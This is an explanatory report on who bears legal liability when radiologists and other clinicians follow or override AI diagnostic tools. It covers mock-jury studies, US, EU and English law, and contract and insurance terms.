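A second federal rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals and doctors who receive federal health funding from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers AI as well as simple paper scoring charts. Since May 2025, these hospitals and doctors have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

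This duty would cover a sepsis model that uses a patient's age, but might not cover a program that uses only the pixels of a scan. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that program if it served some groups worse. A hospital that breaks down its local test results by patient group can more easily comply with the rule and answer a patient who claims the tool was known to fail for people like her.

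### Medical boards and state laws

State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them even when no patient has sued. In April 2024, their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted the position that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI and accountable for resulting harm. A physician should be able to explain why she followed a tool's advice, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the advice, she should record why.

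Under this position, doctors should give reasons whether they accept or reject a tool's advice, which discourages automatic acceptance as well as careless overrides. Under malpractice law, by contrast, a doctor who blindly accepts correct advice has injured nobody and faces no claim. However, the federation's position does not bind individual boards, and a board that adopted it would rarely learn of an unexplained acceptance that ended well.

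State legislatures have mostly addressed other uses of AI. AJMC mentions an Oregon law that stops AI from using protected titles such as "nurse", limits in Illinois on AI therapy without a licensed professional, and growing scrutiny in Texas of AI in insurance decisions. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, but exempts those that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

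Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within their licence and no other law forbids that use. They must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and disclose their use of AI to patients.

The law does not specify how careful a radiologist's review must be. A radiologist who signed an AI-drafted report after a few seconds might claim to have reviewed it, but a patient's lawyer would dispute that. The review requirement would be harder to reconcile with software like Vara's, which can report a normal mammogram without a radiologist opening it.

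## How jurors judge clinicians who follow or override a tool

In most American malpractice trials, a jury decides whether the physician was careless. If usual care is the legal test, a physician who provides it should not be found liable, whatever the tool recommended, but no published verdict shows how jurors weigh a machine-learning diagnosis. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to read short fictional cases and judge the clinician. These mock-jury experiments can randomly vary one fact, such as whether the tool flagged the disease, while keeping everything else the same.

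### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

Tobia and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in March 2020 on a representative sample of US adults. Each participant read a version of Price and colleagues' chemotherapy example, set in a hospital that routinely used the tool. The tool recommended either the usual dose or an unusual one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the dose harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made this decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

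Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 with new US participants and added German adults and physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German judges rely heavily.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
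| Tool recommends usual dose, physician accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Tool recommends unusual dose, physician accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Tool recommends unusual dose, physician gives usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Tool recommends usual dose, physician gives unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the German physicians' highest rating as 60.07, but its other statistics confirm that this should be about 6.07.

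In 2020, participants were harshest on the physician who rejected the usual dose and chose the unusual one, which fits the legal rule. The middle two rows do not fit it, because participants rated a physician who gave the usual dose against the tool's advice slightly lower than one who gave five times as much because the tool recommended it. Using AI only to confirm usual care, the legally "safest" course according to Price and colleagues, may therefore protect physicians less than they expect.

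Tacconelli and colleagues describe the 2023 US results as a replication, and the four ratings came in the same order, but the effect was much smaller. The gap between the ratings for accepting and rejecting a recommendation of the usual dose shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the two ratings for unusual advice no longer clearly differed. Public attitudes may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have affected the ratings.

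The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. In 2020 the final groups ranged from 401 people, where the physician accepted the usual dose, to 284, where the physician rejected the unusual one. If the groups started equal, about a fifth of the first and nearly half of the second were excluded. Tobia and colleagues found similar results when they included everyone, which makes it less likely that the exclusions caused the effect.

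A physician who follows advice to stay out of court may lose more cases than one who overrides it, even if jurors judge overriding more harshly. Jurors' ratings apply only once a patient has come to harm, and the physician's decision also affects how often that happens. Suppose following a piece of advice would harm 10 patients in 100 and overriding it would harm 5. If juries sided with 40% of the patients harmed by following the advice and 60% of those harmed by overriding it, the physician would lose four cases by following it and three by overriding it. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer, one of the researchers, tells physicians to accept usual-care advice unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong.

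### A missed bleed and a missed lung cancer

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, tested diagnosis instead of treatment and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. Xi and Shroff (2025) give the question in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Bernstein and colleagues counted "no" as siding with the patient.

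In a study of 1,334 US adults, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many participants sided with the patient in each version.

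| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the disease | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told of a 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the disease | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told of a 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

More than half of participants blamed the radiologist even when the case involved no AI. When the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag, the share who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer.

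The radiologist was not clearly protected when the tool also missed the disease. The six-point drop for the bleed could easily be due to chance, but with only about 130 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Although the table shows that participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing a bleed the tool had flagged, a tool can still reduce the number of lawsuits a radiologist loses, because it prevents some misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds, all 100 patients would sue, and verdicts matched the participants' judgements. She would lose 56 cases. If a tool flagged half of those bleeds, as it did with the residents' misses in Geneva, and she accepted half of the flags, 75 patients would still sue. At 56% for the 50 unflagged bleeds and 73% for the 25 flagged ones, she would lose about 46 cases.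 The tool would increase her losses only if she rejected more than about three quarters of its correct flags. This calculation leaves out any harm from false flags.

### Why error rates reduce blame

Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is "magic" and always right. Hindsight probably strengthens the effect, because jurors know the patient had a bleed before they judge the radiologist, so the tool's flag looks to them like a clear warning. If they also believe the tool is almost never wrong, they will see no good reason for the radiologist to have rejected the flag.

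Telling jurors that the tool has a false discovery rate of 50% corrects this belief and gives them some idea of the radiologist's position before anyone knew the outcome. Half of the tool's flags are false, so she often has good reason to dismiss one. Telling jurors the tool's overall accuracy would not have the same effect. If they heard only that the tool in the earlier example was right on 94.5% of scans, and not that a third of its flags were false, they might blame the radiologist more.

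Disclosing the false discovery rate had a much weaker effect for lung cancer. It more than removed the extra blame for rejecting a flag in the bleed case, but removed only about 40% of it in the cancer case, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants saw the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

A 50% rate of false flags may help the radiologist more than it should, because a flagged patient still has an even chance of a bleed, which is a strong reason to search the scan again. A more relevant figure for the defence would be how often a bleed is present when the tool flags a scan and the radiologist sees nothing. In Geneva this was about 6%, but that figure would help only a radiologist who could show that she had looked properly.

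The 1% false omission rate probably works differently. Jurors may reason that a bleed must have been very hard to see if such a reliable tool missed it. The researchers' explanation is that reminding jurors of AI's imperfection makes them more tolerant of human error. This fits the 50% figure better than the 1%. The 1% can also mislead when the disease is rare. If 1% of scans showed a bleed, a program that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1%.

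These results give hospitals another reason to test their tools locally, because a defence lawyer needs figures for the specific tool and the kind of patients it was used on. Those figures can also help the patient's case. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one false discovery rate, and jurors would probably be harder on a radiologist who rejected a flag if they were told that 95% of the tool's flags are correct.

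### Reading once or twice

A second experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the tool's output. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, which 282 adults read online. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician needs a CT scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

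In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The researchers call this a double read, but unlike double reading in screening programmes, it involves only one reader, so it is a form of second reading.

In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single read and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read, but the counts work out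 to 41% more likely.

The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier bleed case, so reading first without the tool may remove most of the extra blame for rejecting a correct flag. However, the two figures come from separate experiments.

The study did not examine why the double read helped. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may reward deliberate judgement and see a single read as passive deference to the machine. Passive deference doesn't fit this case well, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the AI's advice. Participants more likely thought she had dismissed the flag too quickly. The two versions also differ both in the number of readings and in whether the first was done without AI. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would show which difference matters.

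Second reading might even hurt a radiologist who changes her mind. If she records a bleed, then withdraws it because the tool flagged nothing, the patient's lawyer has written proof that she saw the bleed. Neither experiment included such a case. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether a double read helps when the AI misses the disease.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes radiology practices longer but should reduce liability. Neither order of reading is clearly more accurate, so a department that chose reading twice to reduce liability would protect its radiologists without necessarily helping its patients.

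### False alarms and defensive testing

Both of Bernstein's experiments concern missed disease, and neither includes a radiologist who harms a patient by accepting a false flag. They therefore can't show whether jurors blame a clinician more for wrongly overriding a tool than for wrongly following one. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants were fairly lenient when following bad advice caused harm. Jurors might be equally lenient about a false alarm, but dosing and diagnosis differ enough that this is only a guess.

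Even if jurors treated missed bleeds and false alarms alike, radiologists would probably still feel more pressure to accept the AI tool's flags than to reject them. A missed bleed can cause brain damage, which gives the patient a strong reason to sue. A false alarm more often leads to an unnecessary scan and some worry, which few people sue over.

This could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues in Penn State's account that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI is too high, and that this puts patients through the discomfort and anxiety of further tests and raises healthcare costs for everyone. Neither experiment measured what radiologists do, so this is his opinion.

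In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents (32%) reported concern about legal vulnerability when overriding the AI, and 20 (31%) agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. The survey didn't link these worries to extra tests.

Defensive tests are also hard to tell from sensible ones. If radiologists in Geneva had ordered a repeat scan whenever the program flagged a bleed that the resident could not see, they would have ordered about 108 in three months and might have found six bleeds, or one for every 18 scans. That is arguably good care, given how dangerous a missed bleed is. Accepting every flag would be much harder to defend in the screening clinic described earlier, where 994 of 1,048 flags were false, especially if the next test was a biopsy.

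### A superhuman burden

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025 that health care organisations expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors, yet leave each physician responsible for knowing when to trust or override it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers as calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden".

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers predict that three problems will together cause hesitation, burnout and more errors. First, physicians have to avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance, and avoiding one makes the other more likely. Second, many AI systems don't reveal how they reached a recommendation, so physicians can't easily tell which error they are about to make. Third, people asked about harm involving AI consistently consider the physician more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator.

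The first two parts are well supported, because a radiologist can't tell from a tool's error rate which of its flags are false. But the law requires only reasonable care, so the burden is superhuman only if jurors ignore that standard and judge physicians by the outcome.

Bernstein's experiments suggest that jurors consider more than whether a radiologist was wrong. All of the radiologists missed a bleed, but the share of participants who blamed them ranged from 34% to 75%, depending on what the tool had found, whether participants heard its error rate and how the radiologist had worked. Some of this variation is unfair, though, because participants blamed radiologists more when the tool had correctly flagged the bleed, which doesn't show that the radiologist searched the scan any less carefully.

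The prediction about burnout and errors is more speculative, and the article includes no measurements of either. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) describes the article's remedy as shifting attention from individual performance to organisational support. The measures Johns Hopkins Medicine lists include checklists for evaluating AI output, data on where the tool helps and where it fails, and simulation training. These would give a physician better information and, if she followed the checklist, evidence of a careful process, but they would not change who a patient can sue.

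### From mock jurors to real trials

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone. Real jurors hear days of evidence and then deliberate, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of a rejected flag. Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random from people like Bernstein's participants, and a jury usually follows its initial majority. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of juries would start with a majority for the patient without AI, compared with 92% when the clinician had rejected a correct flag. The 17-point gap between individuals would become a 36-point gap between juries. Discussion could instead weaken the effect if one juror persuaded the others that the flag looked less convincing at the time.

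Expert witnesses are probably the largest omission. Even without a published error rate, a defence expert could explain that radiologists often dismiss false flags. The patient's expert could show the scan on a screen and point to the bleed, which might make it look far more obvious than it was. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that jurors would normally hear an expert from each side and that the effect of such testimony is unknown.

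The experiments included some legal instruction. Bernstein's team told participants in the 2026 study that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used by their colleagues. A judge would tell jurors much more, including who has to prove what. Participants also did not have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient.

For these reasons, the differences between versions of a case are more informative than the percentages themselves. It is reasonable to tell a radiologist that jurors will probably hold a correct flag against her if she rejects it, and that a local error rate and a recorded first opinion may help her, but not that she has a 73% chance of losing. Even that general advice rests on two experiments by largely the same team, one of which reused the brain-bleed case.

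Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the 2026 study, says in Penn State's account that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to settle. If both sides expect jurors to punish a clinician for rejecting a tool's flag, the patient can demand a larger settlement.

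## Liability and oversight duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Professional judges decide lawsuits over missed tumours in Germany and England, so experiments with mock jurors are a poor guide to the result. Under new European Union rules, a patient who sues the tool's maker does not have to prove that the maker was careless. In England the patient probably does, unless the software came built into a machine.

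### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, even if a hospital uses it as a cloud service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

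The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, courts will also consider the effect of updates and any ability to keep learning after the sale. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that a maker can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused the defect.

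Patients rarely have the evidence to prove any of this, so the Directive lets courts order the maker to disclose it once the patient has made a plausible case. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes the German version, under which a maker may have to compile new documents from information it already holds. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and supervisory authorities.

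Courts can also presume part of the case. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main presumptions, and the table adds the one that applies when a maker withholds evidence.

| What the patient shows | What the court may presume |
|---|---|
| The maker disobeyed a disclosure order | The product was defective |
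| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The maker can rebut each presumption with evidence. The last presumption matters most for machine learning, because a patient may never be able to explain why a model missed her tumour.

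### When the tool and the radiologist miss the same tumour

Suppose a woman in Munich has a chest CT in March 2027. A nodule detection program that the hospital bought in January marks nothing, and the radiologist reports a normal scan. A year later, doctors diagnose her with lung cancer, and a review of the first scan shows a small nodule beside the mediastinum.

Missing the nodule doesn't in itself prove that the program is defective. A program that finds 90% of nodules misses one in ten even when it works as advertised, and nobody is entitled to expect perfection. A single miss is probably not an obvious malfunction either, whereas analysing another patient's scan would be.

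Her case is stronger if the program finds far fewer nodules beside the mediastinum than elsewhere and the maker published only its overall sensitivity. She could ask the court to order disclosure of the score her scan received, the maker's test results by location and complaints from other hospitals. If the instructions warned about that location, her claim against the maker is weaker, but she can ask why the hospital and the radiologist ignored the warning.

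Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a sound version of the program would find 90% of nodules in that position and the defective one finds 60%. Out of 100 such nodules, the defective version misses 40, and the sound version would have missed 10 of those, so the defect explains 30 of the 40 misses, or 75%. But a mark helps the patient only if the radiologist accepts it. If radiologists accept half of the correct marks on nodules they had overlooked, a sound program would have changed the report in only 15 of the 40 cases, or 37.5%. The woman would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her outcome.

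Once the patient has proved the defect, the court may presume that it caused the delay, because late diagnosis is the typical harm from a program that overlooks tumours. This presumption could decide the case unless the maker can show, perhaps from the hospital's override records, that this radiologist would have dismissed the mark even if the program had made it.

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as a radiologist's error, does not lower the maker's liability to the injured patient, though the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The patient can sue both the maker and the hospital, but she can't collect twice for the same loss.

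Her claim against the radiologist and the hospital depends on German negligence and contract law, which the Directive leaves in place. She has to show that the radiologist read the scan carelessly, and the software's failure to mark the nodule is as poor an excuse as it would be in the United States. If the error was gross, German law shifts the burden of proof on causation to the radiologist and the hospital. However, the hospital could argue that the nodule can't have been very obvious if specialised software also missed it. The software's failure may therefore weaken her claim against the hospital, even though it may support her claim against the maker.

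The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume a causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rules for claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still differ from country to country.

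Makers have one defence that might suit AI. In most countries they are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Freeman and colleagues list Germany among the states keeping this defence, while Finland's bill omits it. The defence would not help much in the Munich case, because breaking down the test results by location would have revealed the weakness.

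A hospital can also legally become the manufacturer if it writes its own program or substantially modifies someone else's outside the maker's control. Retraining the model on local patients without the maker's involvement might count as a substantial modification, but choosing a threshold from the settings the maker provides probably doesn't.

### Which patients the new rules cover

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, regardless of the date of the scan. Some summaries still use the Directive's original wording, "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction made the start one day earlier. If the Munich hospital had installed its program in 2024, the woman would have to rely on the old rules and argue about whether software is a product.

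Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith counted three that had done so by August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others, including Germany, had draft laws at that point, and Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its Act on 27 October.

Several states looked likely to miss the deadline. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. On the same date, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government still expected to be on time but had not published a draft. A patient can't normally sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline she would depend on existing national law, which judges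 have to interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### What the AI Act asks of hospitals and makers

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Authorities enforce them, but a patient's lawyer could use a breach as evidence.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has required hospitals using AI since February 2025 to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. The amending law of 2026, known as the Omnibus, appears to require hospitals to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer to ensure a particular level. None of these versions requires a test or a set number of training hours, so a hospital could probably comply with a general course.

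Article 14 of the EU AI Act places most of the duties on the maker, which must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention under-reliance, so a design that made radiologists suspicious of every flag might satisfy this requirement while losing much of the benefit of a good tool. Awareness alone may not prevent over-reliance either, since physicians trained in AI did much worse when the advice contained errors.

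Under Article 26, the hospital has to:

- follow the maker's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

"Authority" and "support" could matter more than training. A radiologist who has to wake a colleague whenever she rejects a flag, but not when she accepts one, has the authority to override the tool but little support in doing so. Six months is a short time to keep logs, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. A hospital that wants to know what its program showed the radiologist should keep the logs for as long as it keeps the patient's scans.

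Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to diagnostic tools yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The later date applies to AI in products, including medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU law. Most diagnostic software is in this group. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, so a program that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department may have to comply eight months sooner.

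From then on, the Act could also help patients who sue the maker. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. If a program gave radiologists no practical way to see its limits or override its result, a patient could argue that it breached Article 14 and was therefore defective.

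### Overriding a tool in England

English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have accepted what she did, even if others would have acted differently. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

Suppose the man on blood thinners has his head scan in Manchester. The AI correctly flags a bleed, but the radiologist overrides it because a spot of the same size and density appeared on a scan from 2024. If expert witnesses show that responsible radiologists would also have reported old calcium, she is not negligent under the Bolam test, even though the man did have a bleed. The judge does not have to decide whether those radiologists are better than others who would have reported a bleed.

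Under Bolitho, the judge can still examine the experts' reasons. A matching spot on an old scan is a logical reason to reject a flag. An expert who testified that many good radiologists ignore the software on principle would struggle to defend that practice if the hospital's tests had shown that 73% of the software's flags were correct. The same two tests apply to a radiologist who accepts a false flag, so English law does not itself favour following the tool.

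The Bolam test is harder to apply to diagnosis than to treatment, because whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), which concerned a misread biopsy, the judge doubted that the test suited such errors but held that he had to apply it. He then used Bolitho to reject the defence expert's opinion and found for the patient. One supporting expert may therefore not be enough to defend a radiologist who misreads a scan.

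In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing law applies to AI. It does not bind courts, which have decided very few cases about AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to clinical negligence and concludes that the Bolam test will remain central.

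According to Clyde & Co, a clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough will find it hard to show that she used reasonable care. The statement also says that a court might criticise a radiologist for working without an AI system that is good at finding tumours, particularly if she has no logical reason for not using it. This is more a future risk than a present one, since she could still defend herself by showing that a responsible body of radiologists works without the system.

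The patient must also prove what would probably have happened with proper care. Clyde & Co say this may be difficult if nobody can recreate the answer the AI would have given when used properly. A language model can answer the same question differently on another day, and the version the doctor used may no longer exist. The firm advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they typed, and how they applied the answer to the patient.

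### The NHS and the gap in product liability

National Health Service (NHS) patients who sue over hospital treatment usually sue the trust that runs the hospital rather than the doctor. The trust is liable for its employees' negligence and also owes patients a duty of its own that it can't delegate.

Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of a trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. If the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for the defect. Clyde & Co note that the trust may be able to recover money from the developer under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but the patient does not have to wait for that dispute to end.

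This helps patients, but it probably doesn't make the trust liable for every wrong result. The trust's duty is to ensure that reasonable care is taken. If the developer tested the program carefully, the trust checked it on local scans and the radiologist read the images properly, a missed tumour may be nobody's fault, and the claim against the trust would then fail.

The patient would turn to the maker, but English law is weaker here than the new EU rules. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but its definition of a product suits physical goods. Clyde & Co think that a scanner with built-in AI might qualify and that a chatbot may not. The same nodule program could therefore be a product when a hospital buys it inside a CT scanner but not when the hospital downloads it. Without strict liability, the patient would have to prove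 that the developer was careless.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, wants to remove this distinction. Its proposals, summarised on its *Product liability* page, would cover software and AI however the supplier delivers them, and let courts presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a new law, so patients in England are unlikely to benefit for several years.

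Northern Ireland is an exception because it has to implement the EU Directive by the same December deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could soon have a claim against a software maker that a patient in Manchester lacks, even if the same program missed both patients' tumours.

The table compares what patients have to prove with the American position.

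| Against whom | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Care below the standard, usually before a jury | Fault under national law | Care that no responsible body of doctors would support, or that lacks a logical basis |
| Hospital | An employee's negligence or the hospital's own | Mostly fault under national law | An employee's negligence or breach of the trust's own duty |
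| Maker | A defect, often with a safer alternative design; courts disagree on whether software is a product | A defect, without proof of fault; courts may presume it | A defect if the AI is built into equipment; otherwise probably negligence |

In each case the patient must also show that the error or defect caused her injury. Of these regimes, only the EU Directive has broad presumptions written for products as complex as AI.

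### British guidance and the regulator

The Taskforce's statement treats professional guidance as part of the evidence of what a reasonable clinician should have done. For doctors in general, the main guidance is the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, which requires them to work within the limits of their competence and keep clear records, whatever tools they use. The council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

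The Royal College of Radiologists recommends training staff in when to override a tool and monitoring disagreements between them. This advice could become evidence against a trust that did neither. The college's draft statement says that radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpretation, but a trust can also be liable for a mistake, because a professional body can't release it from its own duty to the patient.

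Neither body gives radiologists a safe rule such as "follow the tool unless you are certain". This is probably sensible under the Bolam test, because a rule that made one response automatically reasonable would encourage doctors to choose it even when the scan suggested otherwise.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is reconsidering the rules for AI diagnostic tools. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which collected evidence until early February 2026 and planned to make recommendations that year. Its questions included how to divide responsibility among makers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test how to assess new AI devices before wider use.

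The commission can only advise, and device regulation decides which tools may be sold, not who compensates an injured patient. But regulation could change the evidence available in a negligence case. If makers had to publish error rates for each type of patient and keep monitoring them after an update, a radiologist would have better grounds for accepting or rejecting a flag, and a judge applying Bolitho would have better evidence for testing the radiologist's reasons.

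## Contracts, insurance and proposals to move liability

A hospital and a developer can agree in advance which of them will ultimately pay if a patient sues. The patient didn't sign their contract, so it can't take away her right to sue either of them. The contract matters once one of them has paid her and seeks reimbursement from the other.

### Who pays a million-dollar judgment

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient wins $1 million from the hospital. The court dismissed her claim against the developer because it did not consider software a product, so the developer has to contribute only if its contract with the hospital requires it. An arbitrator attributes 60% of the loss to a software defect and 40% to the radiologist's carelessness.

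| Term in the contract | Hospital pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty: the developer promises the accuracy it published | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Disclaimer: the developer supplies the tool "as is" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Cap: the same warranty, but with the developer's total liability limited to one year's fees of $150,000 | $850,000 | $150,000 |
| Developer's indemnity: it reimburses the hospital for any claim to which a defect contributed | $0 | $1,000,000 |
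| Hospital's indemnity: it reimburses the developer for any claim arising from clinical use | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The hospital's indemnity would matter more if the patient had collected the money from the developer, because the hospital would then have to reimburse the developer.

Real contracts combine these terms. If the cap also applied to the developer's indemnity, the indemnity would be worth $150,000 instead of $1 million. An indemnity is also worth only what the developer can pay, which may be very little if the developer is a start-up without insurance.

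Caps also weaken the developer's incentive to fix a defect. If the same defect harmed ten patients and each won $1 million, the developer's 60% share would be $6 million, but under the cap it would still pay only $150,000.

Another common term states that the clinician makes the final decision. HLC similarly advises makers to say clearly in marketing and training that a tool is an adjunct. This wording doesn't directly change who pays or give radiologists more time to check the tool, but it can change how an arbitrator or a court divides the blame. If the arbitrator put 80% of the loss on the radiologist as a result, the hospital's cost under the warranty would double to $800,000. A similar term was one of several reasons HeartWise escaped the negligence claim in Alabama.

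### What malpractice insurance covers

American malpractice policies commonly pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. They cover claims that a doctor treated a patient carelessly, usually regardless of the equipment she used. A radiologist who misses a bleed while using an AI tool should therefore have the same cover as one who misses it without AI, unless her policy excludes AI.

Most malpractice policies exclude liability that a doctor has only because she agreed to it in a contract. If a small practice accepts an AI vendor's standard terms and promises to reimburse the vendor for patients' claims, its insurer could refuse to pay, leaving the practice to pay the vendor itself. Some policies also exclude work outside the doctor's declared specialty or the use of unauthorised devices.

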